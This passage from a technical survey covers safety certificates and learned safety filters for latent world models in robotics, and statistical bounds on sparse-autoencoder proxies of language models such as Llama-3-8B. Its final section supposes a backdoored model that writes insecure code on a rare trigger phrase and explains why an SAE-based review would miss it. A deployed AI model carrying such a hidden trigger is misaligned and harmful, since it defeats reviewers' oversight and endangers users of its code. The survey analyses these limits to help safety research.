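For example, let *L* = 1, γ = 0.04, α = 4 and *D* = 0.3. The margin for model error is 1 × 0.04/4 = 0.01, so true safety is at least −0.31. A perfect latent model would raise this bound only to −0.30.

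A lower limit of −0.31 still permits unsafe states. To guarantee safety, the engineer makes the controller enforce a new barrier function, φ − 0.31. Model error can push this function down to −0.01, so φ stays at or above 0.3. Subtracting the defect of 0.3 leaves a true safety value of at least zero.

The engineer has to verify the barrier condition again for the new function, because the condition is now harder for the controller to meet. When φ = 0.31, the original condition lets φ fall at a rate of up to 1.24, but the new one does not let it fall. A robot with weak brakes might meet the original condition but not the new one. The system must also start with φ at or above 0.3, and if φ is below 0.3 at every latent, the theorem certifies nothing.

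### Which hidden directions are harmless

An engineer who has equations for the hidden coordinates can bound the defect without examining each fiber. Suppose that these coordinates start within *V*₀ of zero, that any two hidden values with the same latent approach each other at a rate of at least *a*, and that the visible part of the system pushes the hidden coordinates with strength at most κ. Mootz and colleagues prove that the hidden coordinates then stay within *V*₀ + κ/*a* of zero. Two states on the same fiber are therefore at most 2(*V*₀ + κ/*a*) apart, and the defect is at most this distance times the steepest slope of *h* along the fiber. For the robot with *a* = 0.8, the limit is 0.5 × 2 × (0.8 + 0.5/0.8) = 1.425, well above the true defect of 0.4.

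Control theorists call a system *detectable* if every part of its state that never shows up in the measurements dies away by itself. Safety transfer requires only a weaker property, which Mootz and colleagues call *safety-detectability*, because a hidden part can grow harmlessly if safety does not depend on it. They prove that a linear system, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of state variables and actions, has a finite defect if it is safety-detectable and has no continuous certificate otherwise. They assume, among other things, that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that no hidden part persists without growing or shrinking. An engineer who knows the equations can check for safety-detectability before training a controller or a barrier function.

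Ordinary training does not ensure that an encoder preserves the unstable part of a system. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) study encoders trained to predict their own next latent, with an extra loss term that keeps the latents spread out. They construct linear systems in which an encoder can discard the entire growing part and still minimize both loss terms. In these systems, the growing part does not affect the decaying part, so an encoder that keeps only the decaying part can predict its next latent perfectly. It can also rescale its latents to have the required spread.

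In cart-pole tests that used camera images and motion measurements, a linear controller designed from the standard latent model failed in all ten trials. The same kind of controller succeeded every time with another encoder, which was trained so that the actions taken during a short window could be recovered from its latents at the start and end of that window. However, two planners that search over sequences of actions succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials even with the standard models. The standard encoders had therefore kept some information about the unstable motion, but their models were too inaccurate near the balancing point for the linear controller.

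For linear systems, Toso and colleagues prove that if the actions can be reconstructed perfectly, the encoder cannot have discarded any direction that actions can reach within the window. The encoder must therefore keep the motion of a pole that the cart can push, but it may discard whether the floor is wet, because the robot's actions don't affect that.

### The cart-pole encoder study

Mootz and colleagues tested whether the two margins are small enough to be useful for learned encoders. They trained small networks to compress the cart-pole's four state variables into two. The plain encoders learned to predict the latent's motion and to preserve what an expert controller needed to choose its actions. The others also had a *safety readout*, a training term that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent. Safety depended only on that position; *h* was 1 at the center of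 the track and 0 at either end, 2 m from the center.

They trained 30 encoders of each kind with the same 30 random seeds. One plain encoder let the cart leave the track, so they excluded it from the comparison of bounds.

| | Plain | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the cart position read from the latent | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Estimated model error γ, range | 0.23 to 2.27 | 0.38 to 3.49 |
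| Average margin for model error, at α = 4 | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound, at α = 4 | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound is usable if the highest value of φ exceeds the sum of the two margins, so that the theorem could certify at least some latents. Model error did not separate the encoders with usable bounds from those without, and it was higher on average for the first group. The estimated defects of the two groups did not overlap. In some plain encoders, a cart near the center and a cart 1.5 m away had almost the same latent.

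None of the plain encoders had a usable bound at any of the four values of α tested. Among the other encoders, the number with a usable bound rose from 3 of 30 at α = 1 to all 30 at α = 8, because a larger α shrinks the margin for model error.

The study shows for which encoders the theorem could be informative. It does not show that safety readouts made the controllers safer, because all 59 controllers in the comparison kept the cart on the track. The excluded encoder is an example of what the theorem guards against. Mootz and colleagues calibrated that encoder's barrier function on the four test runs in which the cart stayed on the track. In the fifth, the cart reached the end of the track while φ was still 0.26.

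The safety readout was trained on the one variable that determined safety. The study therefore supports preserving information about hazards the designer has already identified, but it does not test a way to find hazards the designer has missed.

### Who can measure the defect

Computing the defect requires the true state of the system and a function *h* that gives the true safety of each state. A simulator provides the state, and a laboratory with extra sensors might too, but a deployed robot that has only latents cannot compute the defect. As with failure labels, estimating *h* with another trained network would add errors that the theorem does not cover. Mootz and colleagues trained and tested their encoders on the true state, which camera-based systems normally lack. Even so, they estimated the defect from visited states and a limited search along each fiber, which may miss the worst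 state, so their figures do not certify any encoder. If only logged actions with safe or unsafe outcomes are available, an engineer can instead count how often the two outcomes overlap in latent space, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* does (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026).

Extra sensors can also supply the missing information during training. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a learned safety system that was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With color images alone, the system failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With thermal images as well, it always succeeded. A third version received only color images after training, but its world model had learned to reconstruct thermal images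 during training. It also lifted the pan every time, though at less consistent temperatures, because color images reveal little about heat and an encoder cannot recover information that its input lacks.

Other methods avoid a separate defect margin by using the full state from the start. In *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026) transfer a barrier function from a simple model to a complex system when the equations of both are known. They subtract a margin that depends on the complex system's full state, so two states with the same counterpart in the simple model can receive different safety values.

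*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* verifies a system without using its equations. It maps each latent to a set of possible next latents, to account for every state that shares that latent, and restricts the encoder's architecture so that safe and unsafe regions can be mapped soundly to the latent space. The method handled a system with 26 variables, but it requires recordings of the full state and an assumption about how smooth the dynamics are. It also cannot be applied to an arbitrary pretrained encoder.

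## Safety filters built inside a learned world model

The robot that lifted the pan of wax in Kim and colleagues' experiment ran a *latent safety filter*, a program that checks each action another controller proposes and replaces those it predicts will lead to an accident. Almost every part of the filter is learned. Engineers use such filters for accidents that are easy to recognize in a picture but hard to describe with equations, such as a spill or a collapsed tower.

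### From camera image to override

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced the design. In their main experiment, a robot arm lifts an open bag of Skittles and must not spill any. They built the filter in four steps:

1. They assembled a *world model*, which consists of an encoder that turns camera images into a latent and a network that predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. The encoder was an existing image network. The predictor learned from 1,300 recorded runs, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 showed clean lifts and 150 showed spills.
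2. They labeled the recorded images by hand and trained a *failure classifier*, which assigns a number ℓ(*z*) to each latent *z*. The number is negative if candy has spilled.
3. They trained a *value function* *V*(*z*), which estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it does its best from now on. A negative value means that it can no longer avoid failure. A *fallback policy*, which picks the safest action, learned alongside it. Both trained entirely on futures that the world model predicted.
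4. When the robot runs, the filter predicts the latent that the proposed action would lead to. If the value there is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

Apart from a discount factor that makes training converge, the value function satisfies

*V*(*z*) = min { ℓ(*z*), max over *a* of *V*(*z*′) }

where *z*′ is the predicted latent after action *a*. For example, suppose ℓ is 1 while the bag lies on the table, 0.5 just after the robot has yanked up its closed end, and −1 once candy has spilled. If every action after the yank leads to a spill, the value after the yank is min(0.5, −1) = −1, although nothing has spilled yet. The filter therefore blocks the yank. If lifting the bag by its open end leads to a value of 0.8, the filter allows that.

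Unlike the classifier, the value function can flag a failure before it happens. In a simulated task, an arm had to pull out a block without toppling its two neighbors. In one failed run, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the neighbors began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect the failure until step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the share with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. On the real robot, a deliberately bad controller spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle.

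*WAtcher* (2026) describes a newer filter that generates a short video of each planned group of actions. A trained risk detector then determines whether the robot carries out the actions or retreats. The filter reduced hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8%.

### Which parts anyone has checked

The predictor and the classifier were trained on real recordings and human labels. The value function and the fallback policy were trained only on predictions, so they inherit any errors in the first two. None of the four has a proven error bound, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation lacks formal assurances. They note that even a perfectly computed value function would guarantee only that the robot does its best to avoid failure in its own representation of the world.

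They could check the value function directly in one case, a simulated car that must avoid an obstacle. Using the car's true equations, they computed the exact value of each state and compared it with the value learned from images. The two agreed on whether a state was safe for 97.6% of states, and only 0.3% of all states were unsafe ones that the filter classified as safe. The fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting positions where this was possible. A version trained on the true state and equations did so from 246.

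No one has equations for how a bag of candy moves, so the evidence for that task comes from test runs. The filter still prevented spills when the researchers changed the color of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bag, but the predictor had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

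### Predicted futures outside the training data

Researchers call a predicted future that looks plausible but departs from reality a *hallucination*. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds:

- The encoder replaces an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. Shown a new maze, it may place the player and the goal correctly but reproduce the walls of a maze from the training data.
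- The prediction hardly depends on the action, so the model shows much the same future whatever the robot does.
- A longer prediction includes an impossible event. In the video game Pong, for instance, the ball jumps back into play after a player has scored.

Hallucinations occurred mostly in situations that the training data rarely covered. This is a problem for safety filters because engineers try to avoid accidents when they collect data.

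*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The training data contained no runs in which the car entered a rectangular failure region. The world model predicted that a car driving into the region would jump out and reappear in a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions learns that driving into the region is harmless.

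The maximum in the formula for *V* makes this worse. Suppose a state has ten actions, all of which lead to a crash. If the world model predicts nine of the crashes but wrongly predicts an escape for the tenth action, the state receives the value of the escape, and the fallback policy chooses the tenth action. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the general risk that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

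### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues responded by treating unfamiliar predictions as failures. They trained an ensemble of five small networks (ten for the car) on the same recordings to predict the next latent, starting each network from different random weights. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. The measure of disagreement subtracts the randomness that each network predicts, so a familiar event with an uncertain outcome, such as a coin toss, does not count as unfamiliar.

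If the disagreement exceeds a threshold ε, the filter counts the transition as a failure, while the value function is training and when the robot runs. The filter therefore also learns to avoid states from which the robot could not return to familiar ones. In an extended version, the robot halts if even the fallback action is too unfamiliar.

The table compares this filter with the original design.

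| Test | Original filter | With ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car: unsafe states judged safe | 30% | 5% |
| Simulated car: runs that stayed safe from 181 difficult starts | 63% | 82% |
| Simulated block pulling: failed runs out of 1,000 | 30% | 20% |
| Real Jenga tower: replayed failures that still ended in collapse | 82% | 8% |

Without any filter, 41% of the block-pulling runs failed. The ensemble made the filter more cautious. It intervened 38% of the time instead of 7%, and 8% of runs ran out of time instead of 1%. The Jenga test replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each toppled the tower, so it measures how many failures the filter prevents, but not how often it interrupts a player who is doing well.

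### What the calibrated threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues set ε by *conformal calibration*, which uses held-out examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate on similar new examples below a chosen level. For Jenga, they held back 30 recorded runs and found the 90th percentile of disagreement across the transitions in each run. They set ε to the 28th smallest of these 30 values.

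The method assumes that the new run is *exchangeable* with the 30 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 31 runs is equally likely. The new run's level is then equally likely to have any of the 31 ranks, so it is at most ε with probability at least 28/31, or about 90%. Therefore, with probability at least 90%, at least 90% of the transitions in a new run of the familiar kind will stay at or below the threshold.

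The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar transitions, but not missed hazards. If the five networks always made identical predictions, every disagreement would be zero, and so would ε. The guarantee would hold, but the filter would never flag anything as unfamiliar. The researchers could not calibrate on unseen failures because they had no examples of them. They state that their guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the whole filter, and that the world model can also be wrong about familiar transitions.

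Two later studies found that an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested the type of world model that Seo and colleagues use on four simulated tasks. Long predictions that started from unfamiliar states tended to drift back toward familiar latents. The ensemble's disagreement then fell, even though the predicted state was still far from the true one. An ensemble can therefore detect an unfamiliar step but miss the error that has accumulated since.

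In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone where the simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low because all its members had learned the old speed, and the car hit an obstacle.

### Adapting to observed errors

Cao and Bansal use the robot's observations to detect such errors. After each step, their filter measures the distance between the latent that the world model predicted and the latent that the encoder produces from the new image. It uses past distances to choose a radius, then searches for the lowest value of *V* within that radius of the next predicted latent. The filter allows the proposed action only if this value is above the threshold. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

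A rule called *adaptive conformal inference* sets the radius. In the experiments, the target was for the error to exceed the radius (a miss) in 20% of steps. After a miss, the program lowers a working error rate by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the next radius; otherwise, it raises the rate by 0.01. The two adjustments balance when one step in five is a miss. This works even if conditions change and the steps are not exchangeable.

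However, a very large radius would include latents that match no physical situation, so Cao and Bansal also set a maximum. They calibrate this maximum on recorded runs, which brings back the assumption of exchangeability. With their settings for a real robot arm, their theorem guarantees with a probability of at least 75% that the error exceeds the radius in at most

45% + 17/*T*

of the *T* steps in a run, where 17/*T* is a proportion. For a run of 150 steps, which takes 10 seconds, the limit is about 56%. The theorem would therefore permit errors outside the radius in more than half the steps.

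Even a much tighter limit would not prove the robot safe, because *V* itself comes from the faulty world model. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee. The method also reacts only after an error has appeared, and a hazard that the encoder discards may never cause an error.

They compared their filter with three others in 480 runs on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a trash can with a dustpan. When the world model received camera images that were ten steps old, the best competing filter rescued half as many failing throws as theirs. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) built one of the competing filters, described in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. It adapts its threshold and offers what they call a soft guarantee. Its warning signal compares the value function with that function's training target. Both depend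 on the same world model, so they can agree while both are wrong, as happened with the slippery car.

The ensemble filter of Seo and colleagues did well when the arm made an unfamiliar movement, jerking the tomato out of the dustpan. In a separate simulated task with mistimed predictions or delayed images, it had the fewest failures. But it often treated the situation as unfamiliar and stalled, so Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task more often.

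### Calibrating on failures

If recordings of failures exist, an engineer can calibrate the filter on them and limit missed hazards directly. Kim and colleagues did this with a robot that tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice. They recorded 50 spills and noted the failure probability the world model had predicted for each. They then set the threshold so that the filter would allow about 12% of spills.

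They compared a world model that used only camera images with one that also used a touch sensor on the gripper. The camera-only model often gave low probabilities to movements that caused spills, so it needed a threshold of 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the other. After this calibration, both filters allowed 14% of spills in 50 new trials, but the camera-only filter had to refuse far more safe movements to reach that rate. With an empty bottle, where tilting is harmless, it allowed the movement in 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the other.

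Mootz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how much of this caution is unavoidable with a given latent. They group recorded transitions, each labeled safe or hazardous, into cells with similar latents and actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

For example, suppose 100 safe transitions fall into three cells. The first cell has 40 safe transitions and no hazards, the second has 50 safe transitions and one hazard, and the third has 10 safe transitions and nine hazards. The overlap is 60%, because 60 of the safe transitions share a cell with a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the second and third cells to avoid accepting any recorded hazard, so it refuses at least 60% of the safe transitions.

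Unlike the fiber defect, the overlap can be computed from labeled recordings alone. However, it depends on cell size, and a trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell. The overlap can therefore be used to compare latents, but it does not set a limit on every possible filter.

### The maze study

Mootz and colleagues tested three latents in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball toward a goal. In each episode, a fixed block stands in a random place. The block appears in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. An action consists of five pushes, and it counts as a hazard if the ball touches the block or a wall during the pushes or the braking that follows. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

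The first latent came from the planner's world model, trained without safety labels. The second came from the same kind of model trained with them. The third came from a separate safety encoder, trained only to predict the labels and how long the ball would need to brake.

Each filter used the same small classifier, which gives higher scores to actions that appear more dangerous. To calibrate a filter to a 2% target, the researchers took one hazard from each of 598 episodes and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. A new hazard exchangeable with these has a probability of at most 11/599, or about 1.8%, of scoring below the threshold.

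| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters met the target to within sampling error. The safety encoder had the lowest overlap, and its filter rejected about half as many safe actions as the others. With this filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of episodes that ended in a collision with the block fell from 11% to 1%.

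The planner's encoder had discarded the block. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent refused the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in the other 116. The filter with the safety encoder got both scenes right in 86% of pairs.

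The planner uses the kind of encoder that Toso and colleagues developed, which preserves information about what the robot's actions can affect. The ball cannot move the block, so nothing in this training leads the encoder to keep information about the block. Adding safety labels to the same training helped little, and the jointly trained filter got only 10% of pairs right.

These results come from one maze and one training run for each of the first two latents. The refusal rates also depend on the classifier. Given the full simulator state, including the block's position, the same classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than it did with the safety encoder.

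### Guarantees that hold on average over hazards

The filter on the planner's latent accepted 15.3% of block hazards and still met its 2% target, because most hazards involved walls and it caught nearly all of those. If one kind of hazard makes up a share *p* of all hazards, a 2% target allows the filter to accept up to 2%/*p* of that kind. For a kind that makes up 10% of hazards, that limit is 20%. For a kind that makes up 2% or less, the filter could miss every hazard of that kind and still meet the target.

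An engineer who knows about the block can calibrate a separate threshold on block hazards. For a 2% target, she needs at least 49 recorded examples, since with fewer the threshold would have to lie below every recorded score. The new threshold would limit how many block hazards the filter accepts. But because the encoder discarded the block's position, the filter would still make the same decision wherever the block was, and it would have to refuse more safe actions. She also cannot calibrate separately for a kind of hazard she has not thought of.

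The guarantee also averages over the random actions in the calibration data. A planner chooses its actions to reach a goal, so the hazards it encounters may not be exchangeable with the recorded ones, and the 2% limit does not strictly apply to them. When the planner was in control, 6% of episodes with the safety encoder ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with 1% for the filter on the planner's latent and none for the jointly trained one. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to a planner's actions for future work.

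## Certifying a language model through its sparse autoencoder

The encoders discussed so far compress images or physical states. Researchers also train encoders on the internal activity of language models, so that a safety reviewer can inspect a short list of items instead of thousands of numbers. Her conclusions apply to the model only if the list captures what the model is doing. One part of this transfer premise now has a statistical bound, on the average quality of the model's predictions.

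### From activations to features and back

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called an *activation*. Each activation in Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, has 4,096 numbers.

These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because each may respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents each concept as a direction rather than a single number, and the directions overlap so that more concepts fit. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) treats superposition as compression that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo.

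An SAE processes an activation *h* in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies *h* by a matrix of learned weights and adds learned constants. This gives a score to every feature in the SAE's dictionary, which is much longer than the activation. One SAE for Llama-3-8B has 131,072 features.
2. The SAE sets most scores to zero. Some SAEs remove all negative scores, and others keep only the *k* highest.
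3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score *c*ᵢ by that feature's learned direction *d*ᵢ and adds up the results. The sum is the reconstruction *ĥ*.

Training adjusts the weights and directions to make this quantity small:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ · Σ |*c*ᵢ|

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes using many features. SAEs that keep exactly *k* features don't need the second term. Neither term depends on what a feature means, so people or other models have to label the features afterwards.

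For example, suppose an activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores each feature by multiplying its direction with the activation, number by number, and adding the products. For the activation (3.4, 3.7), the scores are 3.4, 3.7 and 5. If the SAE keeps only the highest score, the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The SAE discards the remainder, (0.4, −0.3).

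### The proxy model

To test whether the remainder matters, researchers run the language model up to the chosen layer, replace the activation with its reconstruction, and run the later layers as usual. The result, called a *proxy model*, has the same weights as the original, but its later layers depend only on the features.

A reviewer who relies on an SAE needs to know whether the proxy predicts like the original model, whether the features' labels are accurate, and whether the original model computes with those features. A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when all activations lie on a single line, infinitely many SAEs reconstruct them perfectly. Two of these SAEs can use almost perpendicular directions, so their proxies would make identical predictions from features that have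 almost nothing in common.

### A bound on the original model's loss

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) addresses the first question with a certificate that puts an upper bound on the original model's average *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts real text. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1/8, the loss on that token is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A uniform guess over Llama's 128,256 possible tokens has a loss of 16.97 bits.

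The statistics require a limit on the loss, but a single token to which the model gave almost no probability could have an enormous loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average the model's probabilities with those of a uniform guess. For Llama, the resulting loss always lies between 1 and about 18 bits, a range of width Δ = 16.97 bits.

They then run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens of web text and record every feature that is ever among the 64 highest scores. These features form a pool, and a restricted version of the proxy uses only features from it. On *N* new sequences of 32 tokens each, they measure three things:

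- the restricted proxy's average loss;
- the *reconstruction gap*, which is the average absolute difference between the losses of the original and the unrestricted proxy on the same sequence;
- the share η of sequences on which the SAE selects a feature outside the pool.

The certificate combines them:

original's expected loss ≤ proxy's loss + reconstruction gap + Δ · η + sampling terms

The proof takes three steps. On every sequence, the original's loss is at most the unrestricted proxy's loss plus the difference between the two. The restricted and unrestricted proxies agree unless a sequence needs a feature outside the pool, and even then their losses differ by at most Δ. Finally, each of the three measured averages could be too low by chance, so the bound adds a margin for each. At 95% confidence, the margins total about 4.41 · Δ/√*N*, which for Llama is 0.75 bits at *N* = 10,000.

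For an SAE at Llama's layer 30, the four parts are 6.206, 0.915, 0.049 and 0.748 bits, which add up to a certificate of 7.92 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate vacuous if it is no better than a uniform guess, and this one is much better than that.

They obtained similar results for two other openly available models. All figures in the table are in bits, except the number of sequences. They calculate the direct bound from the original model's test loss, without using an SAE.

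| Model and layer | Sequences | Original's loss | Proxy's loss | Certificate | Direct bound | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 9.18 | 7.62 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 8.34 | 6.34 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5,008 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 8.24 | 5.59 | 16.97 |

The three SAEs differ in design, training and position, so the table does not show how certification depends on a model's size.

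The certificate for Llama depended heavily on the amount of calibration data. With 0.28 million tokens instead of 2.24 million, 25% of new sequences needed a feature outside the pool. The certificate at *N* = 10,000 rose from 7.92 to 12.05 bits, while the proxy hardly changed.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also shuffled the dictionary, so that each score was multiplied by another feature's direction. The reconstruction gap rose substantially in all three models, so the proxies depend on the learned directions, not only on having 64 nonzero scores. This does not show that the features are interpretable, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note.

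### Llama's early layers fail

The result for layer 30 does not extend to the whole model. The table lists, in bits, the measured terms for SAEs at eight layers. The "lowest possible bound" is the sum of these terms, which the certificate would approach if the number of test sequences grew without limit. The last column shows how often the proxy and the original ranked the same token first.

| Layer | Proxy's loss | Reconstruction gap | Unseen features | Lowest possible bound | Same top token |
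|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.15 | 26.29 | 1% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 0.24 | 25.24 | 0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 0.34 | 19.32 | 15% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 0.88 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 0.34 | 12.52 | 36% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 0.21 | 10.72 | 47% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 0.14 | 10.55 | 50% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 7.17 | 67% |

At layers 4 to 16, the lowest possible bound is above 16.97 bits, so no number of test sequences would make the certificate informative. At layer 4, the proxy is barely better than a uniform guess.

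Layer 16 misses certification by only 0.08 bits. Unseen features account for 0.88 bits there, so a larger calibration set might be enough to certify it. The failures also depend on how many features the SAE keeps per token. Llama's SAEs were designed to keep 192, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 to match the other two models. At layer 30, a stricter form of the certificate first passed with about 5,000 sequences when the SAE kept 64 features, and with about 1,000 when it kept 128. The early layers might also do better with 192 features, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal do not report those results.

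The stricter form must hold simultaneously for every possible pool of the same size. At layer 20, it needs about 450,000 sequences to pass. The ordinary form, which is enough for a pool fixed in advance, would need only about 300 if the measured terms stayed the same.

### Local error and its amplification

An early layer could do badly because its SAE reconstructs the activation poorly or because the many layers that follow magnify a small error. If each layer increased an error by 30%, an error at layer 4 would be about 1,200 times larger after the remaining 27 layers, while an error at layer 30 would grow by only 30% because one layer remains.

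Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal separate local error from amplification by feeding both the original activation and its reconstruction into the next few layers. After each layer, they compare the two results using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The difference after zero or one layer indicates the local error, and its growth after that indicates amplification.

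Both causes contributed. At layers 4 and 8 the local error was already noticeable, and it grew sharply within one or two layers, eventually exceeding 11 bits. At layers 12, 16 and 20 it started smaller but accumulated over more layers. At layers 24, 28 and 30 it started small and hardly grew. If distance from the output were the only cause, the differences after one layer would have been similar everywhere.

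The evidence for low amplification is limited because the model ends before an error at layer 30 can be followed for ten more layers. The pattern also does not hold in GPT-2 Small, where the certificate was about equally tight at all six layers tested.

An SAE with lower local error can even do more damage to the model's predictions. *ReSAE* (2026) removes the part of an activation that a linear formula can predict and trains an SAE on the rest. Its reconstructions were less accurate than those of ordinary SAEs, but using them to replace several layers at once harmed the model's predictions less. An engineer therefore has to run the proxy through to its final output to learn how much a reconstruction error affects the predictions.

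### How much the certificate supports

The SAE isn't needed to bound Llama's loss. With 10,000 sequences, the direct bound is 5.50 bits, compared with 7.92 through the SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and present the certificate as a test of the SAE instead, because the bound would be vacuous if the features had lost most of the information the model uses to predict.

A uniform guess is a weak standard, because a model that ignored the context and predicted every token from its overall frequency would also beat it. The certificate in effect counts the reconstruction gap twice, since the proxy's loss already includes the increase caused by reconstruction. Even so, if the other terms were zero, a proxy could be 5.8 bits worse than Llama and still pass. On a typical prediction, such a proxy gives the actual next token about 1/57 of the probability that Llama gives it.

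Layer 20 passes even though its proxy agrees with Llama on the top token only 36% of the time. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning where guessing scores 50%, the proxy scored 56% and the original 70.5%. Layer 24 passes by a wider margin, but its proxy still failed on a simple deduction. The prompt stated that catalase is an enzyme in a certain tray, that every enzyme in the tray is a protein, and that no protein in the tray is insoluble. The original correctly continued "Therefore, Catalase is not" with the first part of "insoluble", while the proxy continued with "a".

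The reconstruction gap measures how well the proxy matches the model more directly than the full certificate does. From the 10,000 sequences at layer 30, an engineer can state with 95% confidence that the expected gap is at most about 1.15 bits. This average-case bound is far more informative than those for the latent models of Delgrange and colleagues, but it still allows the proxy to differ from the model in many ways. The proxy chooses a different top token a third of the time, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a sequence.

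The bound also holds only for text like the test data, which was 32-token pieces of web pages. Real conversations and programs are much longer, and their later tokens may be harder for the SAE to reconstruct. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) left out the first 200 tokens of each text when measuring SAE errors, because earlier work had found that SAEs reconstruct these more easily.

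To test the effect of different text, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens at random, and the certificates remained informative. The certificates became vacuous when all the tokens were random, but we can learn little about the SAEs from that result, because no model can predict uniformly random tokens better than a uniform guess.

### Behavior in one sequence out of 100,000

Safety reviewers often worry about rare behavior. Suppose a model inserts a security flaw into code whenever a certain phrase appears, and one sequence in 100,000 contains the phrase. Suppose also that the SAE discards the part of the activation that triggers the flaw. The proxy then writes safe code, and a reviewer who studies its features finds nothing wrong.

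The losses of the original and the proxy can differ by at most 16.97 bits on a sequence. If they differ only on sequences with the phrase, the average changes by at most

16.97/100,000 ≈ 0.00017 bits

The sampling terms at *N* = 10,000 are about 4,400 times larger than 0.00017 bits. Reducing them to that size would take about 190 billion sequences, or 6 trillion tokens. A random sample of 10,000 sequences also has a 90% chance of not containing the phrase.

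The term for unseen features does not help much. If the trigger phrase activates a feature that never appeared during calibration, η rises by at most 1 in 100,000, which again adds 0.00017 bits. If the SAE has no feature for the phrase, η may not rise at all.

An experiment with Llama's layer 30 confirms that average loss is insensitive to rare features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed from the pool every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in calibration, about 17,400 features. The proxy's loss rose from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. The certificate, however, became vacuous, because 89% of sequences used at least one removed feature and the bound uses the worst case for each such sequence. This would have happened whether the removed features tracked a security flaw or an unusual spelling.

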